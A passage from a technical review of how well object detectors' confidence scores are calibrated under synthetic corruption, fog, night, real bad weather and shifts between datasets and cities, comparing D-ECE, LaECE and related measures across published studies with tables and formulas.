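A two-point change could be due to chance in one training run or one set of images, and the 2022 paper gives no error bars. But both papers also tested versions of each detector modified to improve calibration, which provide a rough check on the direction of the change.

Temperature scaling is the simplest modification. It divides the network's raw outputs by a constant before converting them to confidences. The others change the training:

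- MDCA penalises a gap between average confidence and average accuracy for each class.
- MbLS limits how far apart the raw outputs for different classes can be.
- TCD combines a penalty like MDCA's with a penalty on the gap between each box's confidence and its IoU.
- Cal-DETR scales down class scores that vary between the layers of a transformer detector, and also trains on blends of the outputs for different objects.

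The table gives D-ECE on ordinary and shifted images.

| Detector and shifted set | Unmodified | Temperature scaling | MDCA | MbLS | TCD | Cal-DETR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deformable DETR, CorCOCO | 12.8 → 10.8 | 14.2 → 12.3 | 12.2 → 11.1 | 15.7 → 12.4 | 11.8 → 10.4 | 8.4 → 8.9 |
| UP-DETR, CorCOCO | 25.5 → 27.5 | 26.4 → 28.2 | 26.5 → 28.6 | 25.4 → 26.5 | 25.2 → 26.8 | 23.9 → 25.5 |
| DINO, CorCOCO | 15.5 → 13.2 | 15.1 → 14.3 | 16.3 → 14.0 | 19.1 → 15.9 | 15.6 → 12.9 | 11.7 → 10.6 |
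| Deformable DETR, fog | 13.8 → 19.5 | 12.6 → 14.6 | 13.4 → 17.1 | 12.1 → 20.0 | 11.9 → 14.3 | 8.4 → 11.9 |
| FCOS, fog | 15.1 → 18.4 | 25.3 → 22.7 | – | – | 9.4 → 5.5 | – |
| Faster R-CNN, fog | 16.2 → 8.4 | 13.6 → 6.3 | – | – | 11.0 → 5.7 | – |

For most combinations of detector and test set, the error changes in a consistent direction across versions of the detector. UP-DETR's error rises on CorCOCO in all six versions, and DINO's falls in all six. Deformable DETR's error rises in fog in all six, and Faster R-CNN's falls in all three. On CorCOCO, Deformable DETR's error falls in five of six versions, and the exception is the version that started with the lowest error. This consistency makes it unlikely that the mixed directions are just noise, although the versions aren't independent repeats, since they share an architecture and a set of test images.

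Kuzucu and colleagues also measured D-ECE for five of these Deformable DETR versions, using models from the methods' official repositories and half of COCO's validation images. Their values differ from those in the table by at most 0.6 points. The shifts on CorCOCO are larger, at about two points, but if a detector returns fewer boxes on corrupted images, its measured D-ECE there will also be noisier.

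FCOS is the exception. Fog raises the calibration error of the unmodified detector by 3.3 points but lowers it in both modified versions. In a further version, with only the class-confidence half of TCD, the error falls from 13.3 to 8.1. The temperature scaling result is the most informative, because dividing the raw outputs by a constant moves no boxes and hardly changes their ranking. AP50 stays within 0.6 points of the unmodified detector's on both clear and foggy images, yet fog lowers the error of the rescaled scores and raises that of the original ones. Whether fog raises or lowers the error therefore depends partly on how the scores compared with precision before the fog, and on which boxes score above the 0.3 threshold.

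The choice of threshold affects measured calibration even on clean images. On COCO, moving from 0.3 to the LRP threshold raises Deformable DETR's D-ECE from 12.8 to 15.0. The same move on CorCOCO lowers D-ECE by a slightly smaller amount.

UP-DETR's errors, by far the highest among the unmodified detectors, call for particular caution for this reason. DETR-family detectors produce hundreds of predictions per image. Park and colleagues show that training rewards one well-calibrated prediction per object and pushes the confidence of the others towards zero, even when their boxes are accurate. A good threshold separates the two groups. Park and colleagues find that 0.3 works for some of these detectors but warn that it may not suit UP-DETR. The threshold may therefore account for some of UP-DETR's 25.5 points on clean images and some of the rise on corrupted ones.

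### Errors that include the fit of the box

LaECE0 responds to corruption more consistently than D-ECE. Kuzucu and colleagues report LaECE0 for eight versions of Deformable DETR trained on COCO, two of them with the group's own post-hoc calibrators, and it rises on COCO-C in all eight. D-ECE fell on CorCOCO in four of these versions (the unmodified detector, MDCA, MbLS and TCD). The models are largely the same, so the disagreement comes mainly from differences in how the studies defined the error, set the threshold and chose the corrupted images.

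On Cityscapes-C, LaECE0 also rises for all six versions of the detector tested. In fog, it falls for the unmodified detector and for Cal-DETR (21.3 to 20.0), but rises for the other four. TCD has the largest rise, from 16.8 to 24.4, although in the 2022 paper FCOS with TCD had the lowest D-ECE of any detector in fog.

For the unmodified Deformable DETR, D-ECE rises by 5.7 points in one foggy result, while LaECE0 falls by 1.8 in the other. This contrast cannot be attributed to the choice of measure alone, because the models also differ. Kuzucu and colleagues trained theirs for longer and on larger images.

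They also report a companion measure, the localisation-aware adaptive calibration error, or LaACE0. It drops the bins and averages the distance between confidence and IoU box by box:

$$\text{LaACE}_0=\frac1K\sum_{c=1}^{K}\frac{1}{n^c}\sum_{i=1}^{n^c}\bigl|\,\text{conf}_i^c-\text{IoU}_i^c\,\bigr|.$$

If two boxes both have a confidence of 0.7 but IoUs of 0.9 and 0.5, their mean IoU is 0.7, so LaECE0 is 0. LaACE0 is 0.2, because it averages the gap between confidence and IoU for each box. LaACE0 is never lower than LaECE0 on the same boxes, because gaps in opposite directions within a bin cancel only in LaECE0.

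| Deformable DETR, uncalibrated | LaECE0 | LaACE0 | LRP error |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | 12.7 | 27.1 | 57.3 |
| COCO-C | 14.6 | 28.7 | 71.5 |
| Cityscapes | 20.3 | 26.0 | 57.2 |
| Cityscapes-C | 21.4 | 25.6 | 80.2 |
| Foggy Cityscapes | 18.5 | 22.3 | 69.4 |

On Cityscapes-C, LaACE0 falls slightly while LaECE0 rises by 1.1 points for the same detections. The average box has a score slightly closer to its true IoU than on clean images, but the remaining gaps cancel less within each bin. Part of the rise in LaECE0 may be an artefact of the binning. With 25 bins for each of eight classes, a rare class such as trains may have only one box in some bins, and the two measures are identical in a bin with one box. If corruption leaves fewer boxes per bin, LaECE0 moves closer to LaACE0 even if the scores are no worse. The rise is therefore weak evidence that corruption harmed this detector's calibration,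 even though its LRP error rose by 23 points.

### Recovering accuracy in fog

If lower accuracy can come with either a higher or a lower calibration error, the same might be true of higher accuracy. The 2022 paper by Munir and colleagues offers a test of this, with three detectors trained on both labelled clear images and unlabelled foggy ones. EPM and SSAL build on FCOS, and SWDA builds on Faster R-CNN. The table compares each with its base detector on Foggy Cityscapes.

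| Detector | AP50 in fog | D-ECE in fog |
|---|---|---|
| FCOS, clear images only | 20.4 | 18.4 |
| EPM | 38.6 | 15.7 |
| SSAL | 35.0 | 22.1 |
| Faster R-CNN, clear images only | 22.7 | 8.4 |
| SWDA | 36.6 | 11.2 |

All three methods recover much of the lost accuracy, but two of them have a higher calibration error than the detector they started from.

SSAL's calibration error may have risen because the method uses the detector's own confident detections on foggy images as labels and treats them as certain. Munir and colleagues argue that this can teach the detector to be overconfident, since some of those labels are wrong. When they softened the labels according to how uncertain the detector was about each box, D-ECE fell from 22.1 to 19.5, but AP50 also fell by 0.8 points. The lower D-ECE supports their explanation, although it was still higher than for the FCOS detector that had never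 trained on fog.

### A benchmark that lets the detector decline

The tests so far require a detector to process every image, however badly corrupted. In practice, a vehicle or robot could pass an unusable image to a person or rely on another sensor instead. Oksuz, Joy and Dokania (2023) therefore proposed a task called self-aware object detection, in which the detector must accept or reject each image and return accurate detections with calibrated scores for the images it accepts.

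The benchmark has a version for everyday scenes and one for driving. Each has three kinds of test images, with different rules:

| Test images | What the detector should do |
|---|---|
| 45,000 uncorrupted images from a different dataset than the training images (Obj45K or BDD45K) | Accept. Rejection carries a penalty. |
| The same images with a random corruption at severity 1 or 3 | Accept. Rejection carries a penalty. |
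| The same images with a random corruption at severity 5 | Accept or reject, with no penalty for rejection, because too little of the scene may be visible |
| 110,000 images without any object of the training classes | Reject. Acceptance carries a penalty. |

The images without known objects come from Objects365, from the nature photographs of iNaturalist and from SVHN, a collection of house numbers.

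Oksuz, Joy and Dokania converted ordinary detectors for this task in three steps. First, they rejected an image if the average confidence of its three most confident detections fell below a cut-off. To set the cut-off, they needed images that the detector should reject, so they made some by blanking out every annotated object in the validation images. Second, they chose an operating threshold for each class by minimising LRP error. Third, they fitted a straight line for each class that maps raw confidence to corrected confidence, using a box's IoU as the target for correct detections and 0 for false alarms.

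The results below are for recalibrated scores, unlike those above, which come from uncalibrated detectors. LaECE, the error reported here, compares confidence with the product of precision and the mean IoU of correct boxes. Rank & Sort R-CNN is a two-stage detector that learns by ranking its boxes.

| Detector | Uncorrupted → corrupted set | LRP error | LaECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | Obj45K → Obj45K-C | 74.9 → 84.4 | 17.3 → 18.1 |
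| Rank & Sort R-CNN | Obj45K → Obj45K-C | 73.9 → 83.5 | 17.1 → 17.8 |
| ATSS | Obj45K → Obj45K-C | 74.0 → 83.2 | 16.6 → 18.2 |
| Deformable DETR | Obj45K → Obj45K-C | 72.3 → 81.9 | 16.4 → 17.9 |
| Faster R-CNN | BDD45K → BDD45K-C | 73.1 → 83.0 | 9.5 → 7.2 |
| ATSS | BDD45K → BDD45K-C | 71.5 → 81.5 | 8.8 → 6.8 |

Corruption raises LRP error by 9 to 10 points in every row. Calibration error rises slightly for all four detectors on everyday images and falls by about two points for both detectors on driving images. Faster R-CNN and ATSS appear in both halves of the table, so architecture alone can't explain the difference.

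The uncorrupted images in this benchmark come from BDD45K, while the detector was trained on nuImages. Its LRP error is 73.1 on BDD45K, compared with 54.3 on nuImages validation images. The fall in LaECE from 9.5 to 7.2 is therefore the effect of adding corruption to a dataset shift that had already made detection much worse. It can't show how calibration error would change from images like those in training to corrupted ones.

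Recalibration and rejection could also have affected whether LaECE rose or fell under corruption. Oksuz, Joy and Dokania removed parts of their method from Faster R-CNN on everyday images, which provides a partial check. Under corruption, LaECE rose from 17.2 to 18.1 with the fitted lines used for recalibration, and from 41.7 to 43.9 without them. Switching to a different cut-off for rejecting images left the corrupted figure at 18.1. Neither the recalibration nor the choice of cut-off therefore explains the rise on everyday images. The check doesn't cover the driving images, where the error fell.

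The benchmark avoids rewarding a fall in calibration error that accompanies a collapse in accuracy. It combines LRP error and LaECE, both as fractions, into a quality score:

$$Q=\frac{2\,(1-\text{LRP})(1-\text{LaECE})}{(1-\text{LRP})+(1-\text{LaECE})}.$$

*Q* is a harmonic mean, so it stays close to the worse of its two components. For Faster R-CNN on driving images, *Q* falls from 41.5% to 28.8% under corruption. If LaECE had stayed at 9.5 instead of falling to 7.2, *Q* would have been only about 0.1 points lower. The overall score is the harmonic mean of *Q* on uncorrupted images, *Q* on corrupted images and a measure of how well the detector separates images to accept from images to reject. The best detector scores 43.5% on everyday images and 44.7% on driving images.

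### Tests from 2026

Most of these figures are from 2022 to 2024. *Query2Uncertainty*, a newer paper, tests two three-dimensional detectors, which place boxes in space around a vehicle. One, PETR, uses images from six cameras. The other uses laser scans, which it processes with a component called SECOND. Both were trained on nuScenes, a driving dataset, and tested on corrupted images and scans from MultiCorrupt, which covers ten types of corruption at three severities.

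| Uncalibrated detector | D-ECE | LaECE |
|---|---|---|
| PETR, cameras | 8.6 → 13.0 | 27.2 → 29.1 |
| SECOND, laser scanner | 15.5 → 22.5 | 17.4 → 21.6 |

All four errors rise, and D-ECE rises by about half for both detectors. This is better evidence of harm than a single result at a threshold of 0.3, because each figure is an average over twelve thresholds from 0.05 to 0.60 and counts every class equally. However, the shifted figures also average over all the corruptions and severities, which could hide a condition in which the error falls.

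PETR's LaECE is high even on clean data, probably because of how this version of the measure scores position. A matched box gets the full score only if its centre is exactly right, half if it is one metre off, and zero at two metres. Distance estimates from cameras are less precise than those from laser scanners, so a camera detector can find an object and still score poorly on its position. With LaECE already so high, corruption adds only 1.9 points to it, compared with 4.5 to PETR's D-ECE.

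In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (2026), Mahin, Das and colleagues measured the calibration of current two-dimensional detectors in real bad weather. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) gives calibration errors before recalibration on ordinary Cityscapes images. Among open-vocabulary detectors, the error is 1.5 points for OWL-ViT, 5.5 for YOLO-World and 6.3 for Grounding DINO. It is 1.9 for YOLOv8 and 5.8 for RT-DETR. The same table gives 8.5 for Faster R-CNN, about half its D-ECE in the 2022 paper, so the two papers' figures are not directly comparable. The 2026 figures still show that some newer detectors have low errors on clear images. The errors of OWL-ViT and YOLOv8 are too low to fall much in fog, whereas Faster R-CNN's D-ECE started at 16.2 in the 2022 paper and could fall by 7.8 points.

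## What happens in real bad weather and at night?

BDD100K includes driving scenes from day and night, but Munir and colleagues tested their detectors only on the daylight images, about 5,200 of the 10,000 in the validation set. Their BDD100K results therefore don't cover night driving. The results they label "Weather" come from synthetic fog.

Few studies measure calibration on photographs of real bad weather. One study in Taylor's review uses ExDark, a collection of low-light photographs, but reports only accuracy. The results on BDD45K and those of a study of prediction sets in adverse driving conditions combine all types of weather. The remaining evidence is mainly one preprint on thresholds, one table of calibration errors by type of weather, a laboratory test with a single car, and some results from a related task.

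### A budget of missed objects

Taylor's own preprint concerns the operating threshold. The detector is YOLOv8x, the largest YOLOv8 model, with its COCO-trained weights unchanged. The test images are 889 photographs from DAWN (256 of fog, 187 of rain, 243 of sand and 203 of snow) and 8,090 from BDD100K, in seven combinations of weather and time of day. The aim is to miss, on average, at most 20% of the objects in an image.

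Taylor sets the threshold with a method called conformal risk control. Let $R(\tau)$ be the average share of objects that the detector misses at threshold $\tau$ on $n$ labelled images. The method picks the highest threshold for which

$$\frac{n}{n+1}\,R(\tau)+\frac{1}{n+1}\le 0.2.$$

The second term allows for the limited number of images by counting one extra image in which the detector misses every object. With 128 images, half of the fog images, the average share of missed objects has to be 19.4% or lower. The expected share of missed objects in a new image is then at most 20%, provided the new image comes from the same source as the others.

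| Test images | Images used to set the threshold | Objects missed | False alarms per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAWN, fog | All four DAWN conditions together | 25.1% | – |
| DAWN, each condition | The same condition | 18.8–19.4% | 1.6–6.2 |
| BDD100K, night | Clear days | 28–36% | – |
| BDD100K, night | The same condition | Within the 20% budget | 43–117 |

In 98% of 200 random splits of the images, the single threshold for all of DAWN exceeded the budget in fog. A threshold set on clear-day images did worse at night. Separate thresholds met the budget everywhere, but doing so at night meant letting through dozens of false alarms per image.

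In a night image with 12 objects, about the average in BDD45K, reducing misses from 36% to 20% recovers about two objects. The detector then returns about 10 correct boxes and 43 to 117 false ones, so its precision is between 8% and 18%. At night, some real objects score as low as the many boxes that the detector places on background, so any threshold low enough to recover these objects also lets through many false boxes.

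The strict budget for missed objects also contributes to the number of false alarms. Between 11% and 18% of objects never get a matching box, even when the detector keeps everything with a score above 0.001. Where that share is 18%, the detector can meet a 20% budget only by keeping almost 98% of the objects it finds. A 30% budget would probably produce far fewer false alarms. The preprint gives no separate false-alarm count for clear days at the same budget, so it is unclear how many of the false alarms are due to darkness. The gap between DAWN and BDD100K does not mean that night is harder than fog, because the two datasets differ in much more than weather.

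### Low scores can still be calibrated

These results don't show that the scores are miscalibrated at night. If one in fifty of the boxes scored 0.02 in the dark is correct, those scores are calibrated, however many pedestrians the detector misses.

Another result suggests that a given score means roughly the same probability in all weather. Taylor's decision rule depends on λ, the number of false alarms worth accepting to avoid one miss. If scores kept exactly the same meaning, the best threshold for a given λ would be the same in all weather, and setting a separate threshold for each condition would bring no benefit. Taylor found that separate thresholds changed the total of misses and false alarms, weighted by λ, by a factor of only 0.98 to 1.03. This is weak evidence for stable scores, because the weighted total usually changes little near the best threshold. A user who wants the same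 miss rate in all conditions needs a different threshold at night, but a user who keeps λ fixed may not.

There is clearer evidence of miscalibration in fog, but it concerns a model added to the detector, not YOLOv8x's own scores. Taylor trained this model on 3.34 million boxes from BDD100K to estimate the probability that a box is real, using detector outputs such as the score, the class probabilities, the box's position and its overlap with stronger boxes. Its calibration error on BDD100K validation images is 0.11 points. That average covers about 150 boxes per image if the validation images resemble the training images. Most of those boxes are background with a probability near zero, so a small error is easy to achieve.

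On DAWN's foggy photographs, the same model is underconfident. With λ = 10, the rule keeps a box if its estimated probability is at least 1/11, or 9.1%. Among the foggy boxes near that cut-off, 17% are real. The rule therefore probably discards some boxes just below the cut-off that are worth keeping at the user's chosen λ.

Separate thresholds also require a vehicle to know which condition it is in. Taylor's attempts to estimate the weather from the camera image failed to isolate fog. In *Detector Operating Behavior Inference via Data-Space Sampling*, Becker, Weiss and Hübner (2026) trained a small network to predict recall, precision and false alarms at every threshold under the current conditions, without identifying the weather, from the detector's internal features for a single image. Most of their tests use synthetic corruptions. When they grouped BDD100K images by natural scene and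 time of day, the network predicted the detector's behaviour better than an average over all conditions did, but using its predictions to choose thresholds brought only small gains.

Taylor's preprint reports work in progress. The planned additions are recalibration for each condition, tests with a smaller detector and lower image resolution, and a guaranteed miss rate for the rule based on λ. The DAWN results come from only about 200 images per condition.

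### Calibration error by condition

Mahin and colleagues provide the most direct evidence. They trained five detectors on 12,424 clear daytime images from BDD100K, then tested them on other clear BDD100K images and on ACDC images of real fog (490 images), rain (1,661), snow (496) and night scenes (487). Their calibration error is the same as D-ECE, with an IoU threshold of 0.5. The table shows this error in points and the share of AP50 that each detector lost at night.

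| Detector | Clear | Fog | Rain | Snow | Night | AP50 lost at night |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8n | 1.6 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 58% |
| YOLOv8m | 2.0 | 1.3 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.4 | 53% |
| YOLO11m | 2.1 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.4 | 54% |
| Faster R-CNN | 20.2 | 24.4 | 28.4 | 23.7 | 25.6 | 50% |
| DETR | 43.8 | 53.1 | 54.8 | 53.9 | 57.9 | 63% |

All five detectors lose at least half of their AP50 at night. As with synthetic corruption, whether calibration error rises or falls depends on the detector. The three YOLO detectors nevertheless have a lower calibration error in every ACDC condition than on clear days, while the other two have a higher error in every condition.

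The size of the increase in calibration error doesn't track the loss of accuracy either. Faster R-CNN's calibration error rises most in rain, by 8.3 points, although its AP50 falls by only 19% there. DETR's calibration error rises by 9.3 points in fog, where its AP50 falls by just 3%.

YOLOv8m misses many more pedestrians at night than on clear days, but the boxes it reports are correct about as often. Its recall falls from 54% to 32%, while its precision rises slightly, from 74% to 78%.

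The size of DETR's error also suggests its direction. Confidence can't go below zero, so an underconfident detector's average gap between confidence and precision can't exceed its precision. DETR's precision at night ranges from 6% for trucks to 35% for pedestrians, far below its error of 57.9 points. If the precision and error were measured on the same boxes, DETR must be heavily overconfident.

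Several features of the experiment limit what it can show about weather:

- The dataset changes along with the weather, and there is no clear-weather test on ACDC. Faster R-CNN and two of the YOLO detectors score at least as high in ACDC's fog as on clear BDD100K images. Fog is unlikely to help a detector, so those ACDC images are probably easier in other ways.
- Mahin and colleagues don't state the confidence below which they discarded boxes. If they kept nearly all of them, large numbers of background boxes with scores near zero could explain the YOLO detectors' low errors.
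- DETR is a weak example of a transformer detector here. Its AP50 is 28 even on clear days, compared with 56 for Faster R-CNN and 68 for YOLO11m.
- The night images contain 2,000 cars but only 57 buses and 22 trucks, and the AP50 figures give each class equal weight. For cars alone, the loss at night is between 22% and 34%.

### Scores on individual vehicles

A controlled test can remove the difference between datasets. In *Safe Autonomous Driving in Adverse Weather*, Sezgin, Vriesman and colleagues (2023) drove a white Audi towards a fixed camera in a test hall with artificial rain and water-based fog. The car started 20 m away and approached at 15 to 20 km/h. As it came closer, they recorded the confidence of a YOLOv5 detector they had trained on BDD100K.

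By day, scores in light rain (16 mm per hour) and heavy rain (98 mm per hour) were similar to those in dry conditions. Fog with a visibility of about 8 m lowered the scores sharply, and they recovered only when the car was close. This fog is far denser than the densest version of Foggy Cityscapes, which has a visibility of about 150 m. At 8 m visibility, the formula for synthetic fog implies that only about 15% of the light from a car 5 m away would reach the camera.

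The scores were much lower in the dark than by day, and the detector often missed the car altogether, even though nearly half of its training images showed night scenes. However, the hall was darker than most streets, with the car lit only by its own lights.

This test isolates the weather's effect on the scores, because the car, camera and hall stay the same. It can't measure calibration, since the car is always there and every correct box on it counts as a success. The test does show that confidence scores for real objects fall in fog and darkness, and Taylor's false-alarm counts suggest the same happens on the road.

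Detectors can make wrong predictions with high confidence at night. *Learning Capability Boundaries of Vehicle Perception under Adverse Weather* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) shows a night scene from ACDC in which Faster R-CNN labels a train as a bus with a confidence of 0.999. The box fits the train well, with an IoU of 0.92, but D-ECE counts it as a false alarm because the class is wrong. This is a single example, so it doesn't show how common such errors are.

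### Evidence from semantic segmentation

Some further results come from semantic segmentation, a different task in which a network assigns a class, such as road, car or sky, to every pixel. The dataset paper *ACDC* (2021) reports separate results for night, rain and snow, using a measure that combines label accuracy with the quality of the confidence scores. Each result uses training and test images from the same condition, so these results don't measure the effect of a shift.

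de Jorge, Volpi and colleagues (2023), in *Reliability in Semantic Segmentation*, did test networks under shift. They trained them on Cityscapes and measured calibration on ACDC, with fog, rain, snow and night combined. In a comparison of eight trained networks, the calibration error was between 0.7 and 1.9 points on Cityscapes and between 18 and 21 points on ACDC. It rose steeply for every network.

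The difference in task may partly explain the contrast with the mixed results for detectors. A segmentation network has to label every pixel, so a pedestrian it can't recognise in the dark still counts towards its calibration error, whereas a detector can output no box for that pedestrian and so keep the miss out of its calibration error.

De Jorge and colleagues found that temperature scaling fitted on clear images from Cityscapes helped little on ACDC, where the networks' calibration errors remained far higher than on Cityscapes. A small additional network that chose a separate temperature for each pixel reduced the errors on ACDC considerably more, even though it was also trained only on Cityscapes.

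## What happens when a detector is tested on another dataset or in another place?

When Mahin and colleagues tested detectors in real bad weather, they changed the dataset as well as the weather. Other experiments change the dataset without adding fog or darkness. In these experiments, accuracy usually falls sharply, while calibration error rises in some and falls in others.

### Between driving datasets

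Most of the figures come from two papers by Munir and colleagues, who tested FCOS and Faster R-CNN in 2022 and Deformable DETR in 2023. The table gives results for the unmodified detectors, none of which had trained on images from the second dataset. The rows marked "cars" cover only cars.

| Detector | Training → test dataset | AP50 | D-ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS | Sim10k → Cityscapes, cars | 79.2 → 37.6 | 16.1 → 12.2 |
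| FCOS | KITTI → Cityscapes, cars | 94.1 → 37.4 | 15.1 → 13.0 |
| FCOS | Cityscapes → BDD100K | 44.9 → 19.5 | 15.1 → 19.5 |
| Faster R-CNN | Sim10k → Cityscapes, cars | 66.2 → 33.9 | 23.7 → 13.9 |
| Faster R-CNN | Cityscapes → BDD100K | 38.3 → 23.3 | 16.2 → 16.3 |
| Deformable DETR | Sim10k → BDD100K, cars | 90.7 → 46.6 | 10.3 → 7.3 |
| Deformable DETR | Cityscapes → BDD100K | 49.5 → 21.9 | 13.8 → 11.7 |

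The detectors lose between 39% and 60% of their AP50. D-ECE falls in five rows, rises in one and barely moves in one.

In the transfers that count only cars, D-ECE fell in 15 of 17 cases, including versions modified to improve calibration, and rose by at most 0.4 points in the other two. The results are less consistent from Cityscapes to BDD100K. FCOS's D-ECE rose in all four versions. Faster R-CNN's stayed within 0.1 points in two versions and fell by 1.4 in the third. Deformable DETR's fell from 13.8 to 11.7 in the unmodified version but rose in four of the five modified ones, so the fall is weak evidence that this detector's scores are better calibrated on BDD100K.

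The D-ECE of Deformable DETR with temperature scaling was nearly twice as high on BDD100K (24.5) as on Cityscapes (12.6), even though Munir and colleagues had used BDD100K training images to choose the temperature.

As with corruption, accuracy is a poor guide to calibration error. The Cityscapes-trained Faster R-CNN has nearly the same AP50 in dense synthetic fog (22.7) as on BDD100K (23.3), but its D-ECE is about twice as high on BDD100K (16.3, compared with 8.4 in the fog).

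Newer detectors can have lower calibration errors on unfamiliar data. *Generalized Diffusion Detector* (2025) uses features from an image-generating model to handle new datasets. Its D-ECE is 8.5 on BDD100K, 8.7 on Cityscapes and 5.5 on Clipart (a set of drawings), all lower than the scores of the Faster R-CNN it is compared with.

### Between collections of everyday photographs

Kuzucu and colleagues also tested Deformable DETR, trained on COCO, on Obj45K. Its accuracy fell about as much as it does under synthetic corruption, so the two kinds of shift can be compared directly.

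| Uncalibrated Deformable DETR | LRP error | LaECE0 | LaACE0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | 57.3 | 12.7 | 27.1 |
| COCO-C | 71.5 | 14.6 | 28.7 |
| Obj45K | 72.0 | 16.4 | 35.8 |

LaECE0 rises about twice as much on Obj45K as on COCO-C, and LaACE0 rises more than five times as much. LaACE0 uses no bins, so binning can't explain its rise. For this detector, new photographs weakened the match between its confidence scores and how well its boxes fit the objects much more than corruption did.

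These changes also undid most attempts at calibration. Kuzucu and colleagues fitted two post-hoc calibrators, Platt scaling and isotonic regression, to COCO validation images. Platt scaling multiplies the raw output by one constant and adds another, while isotonic regression fits a curve that can take any shape as long as it never decreases.

| Version of Deformable DETR | LaECE0 on COCO | LaECE0 on COCO-C | LaECE0 on Obj45K |
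|---|---|---|---|
| Uncalibrated | 12.7 | 14.6 | 16.4 |
| Cal-DETR | 11.6 | 13.8 | 18.8 |
| Platt scaling | 9.6 | 12.8 | 17.0 |
| Isotonic regression | 7.7 | 10.7 | 17.2 |

Isotonic regression keeps most of its advantage in LaECE0 on COCO-C but loses all of it on Obj45K. Cal-DETR has the lowest error of the five training methods on COCO and the highest on Obj45K. Across all eight versions that Kuzucu and colleagues tested, LaECE0 ranges from 7.7 to 16.5 on COCO but only from 16.3 to 18.8 on Obj45K, so a good result on COCO is almost no help in predicting the result on Obj45K. The calibrators keep a small advantage on Obj45K in LaACE0, where isotonic regression scores 33.3 and the uncalibrated detector 35.8.

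A new dataset can also be easier for a detector. In *A Review of Uncertainty Calibration in Pretrained Object Detectors*, Huseljic, Herde and colleagues (2022) retrained the last layers of DETR and Faster R-CNN, both pretrained on COCO, on two subsets of COCO. One subset had ten traffic classes, such as cars, people and stop signs, and the other had only giraffes and elephants. They then tested the detectors on OpenImages photographs of the same classes, in roughly the same proportions.

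They used several calibration errors, two of which are reported below in points. The top-label error compares a detector's highest class probability with how often that class is correct. Unlike D-ECE, it includes missed objects, which it treats as confident predictions of background. The precision-based error is closer to D-ECE because it leaves out background predictions and misses, but it covers the probabilities of all classes.

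| Detector | Classes | AP, COCO → OpenImages | Top-label error | Precision-based error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETR | Traffic | 48.8 → 38.1 | 3.6 → 6.7 | 4.4 → 7.3 |
| Faster R-CNN | Traffic | 47.3 → 38.7 | 5.7 → 13.5 | 6.1 → 10.8 |
| DETR | Animals | 70.1 → 71.8 | 1.9 → 1.9 | 4.6 → 4.0 |
| Faster R-CNN | Animals | 63.9 → 64.8 | 6.1 → 5.8 | 12.2 → 9.5 |

On the traffic classes, the top-label error roughly doubled. Extra misses may account for part of that, but the precision-based error also rose, by two thirds for DETR and three quarters for Faster R-CNN. (The detectors' predictive entropy, a measure of how spread out their class probabilities are, showed no noticeable change.)

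On the animal images, accuracy improved slightly and calibration error fell or stayed the same. Huseljic and colleagues attribute this to the animals in the OpenImages subset being about 50% larger than those in COCO, with fewer of them per image. The gains are small and reported without error bars, but the explanation is plausible, and shifted data need not be harder for a detector than the original data.

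The result also depends on which boxes are evaluated. When Huseljic and colleagues used all of Faster R-CNN's raw boxes, before removing duplicates and low-scoring boxes, its top-label error on the traffic classes fell from 6.5 to 5.6 points instead of more than doubling.

### What changes along with the dataset

FCOS lost 60% of its AP50 between KITTI and Cityscapes, and 57% between Cityscapes and BDD100K. KITTI is a German dataset and Cityscapes covers Germany and its neighbours, while BDD100K comes from the United States. The similar losses are evidence against attributing the drop on BDD100K to an unfamiliar country.

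In *Generalization Under Scrutiny*, a survey of detection across datasets, Deshmukh, Hambarde and Proença (2026) distinguish several causes of such losses: changes in the look of the images, the mix of classes, the layout of the scenes, the size of the objects and the annotators' rules. In the driving transfers, most of these change at once. KITTI's cameras had a different viewing angle from Cityscapes' and captured a wider scene. Sim10k's images come from the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*, so moving to Cityscapes changes the streets, the camera and how the images are formed.

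Detection accuracy depends heavily on object size. The FCOS detector trained on Sim10k has an AP of 36.6 on large objects in Cityscapes but only 3.8 on small ones. A test set with more nearby cars, which appear larger, would therefore give the same detector a much higher AP, regardless of country.

Two of the causes can change the calibration error even if the detector treats every object as before. One is a difference in labelling. Suppose a detector returns 100 boxes with a confidence of 0.8, and 80 of them are correct. Its D-ECE is zero. If the annotators of a second dataset don't label distant cars, and 10 of the correct boxes surround such cars, those boxes count as false positives. Precision drops to 0.70, and the detector appears overconfident by 10 points. Differences in the rules for how tightly a box should fit have a similar effect on boxes near the IoU threshold.

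The mix of classes also affects D-ECE, which pools all detections and so is dominated by common classes. In the training scenes of Waymo's driving dataset, pedestrians make up 41% of the labelled vehicles and pedestrians in San Francisco, but 10% in Phoenix and Mountain View combined. A hypothetical detector that was overconfident by 5 points on vehicles and 20 on pedestrians everywhere, and whose detections followed those proportions, would have a D-ECE of 11.1 points in San Francisco and 6.5 in Phoenix and Mountain View. LaECE avoids this problem by averaging over classes.

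### Keeping the sensors and changing the city

Splitting one dataset by city tests the effect of geography more fairly, because the sensors and labelling rules stay the same. *Scalability in Perception for Autonomous Driving* (2019), which introduced Waymo's dataset, includes such a test for a three-dimensional detector that uses laser scans. The test divides the data into San Francisco and a "suburban" area that combines Phoenix and Mountain View. The accuracy measure is AP weighted by how well the detector judges the direction an object faces.

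| Test area | Objects | Trained in the same area | Trained in the other area | Trained in both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suburban | Vehicles | 44.0 | 36.7 | 45.3 |
| San Francisco | Vehicles | 49.2 | 42.5 | 50.3 |
| Suburban | Pedestrians | 20.6 | 19.9 | 25.7 |
| San Francisco | Pedestrians | 47.6 | 29.7 | 46.0 |

For vehicles, training in the wrong area lowers the score by about seven points, whether the detector is tested in San Francisco or in the suburbs. The pedestrian results are harder to interpret because the San Francisco training scenes contain 2.0 million labelled pedestrians and the suburban ones 210,000. The suburban detector's poor result in San Francisco may be due as much to having fewer training examples as to the change of location.

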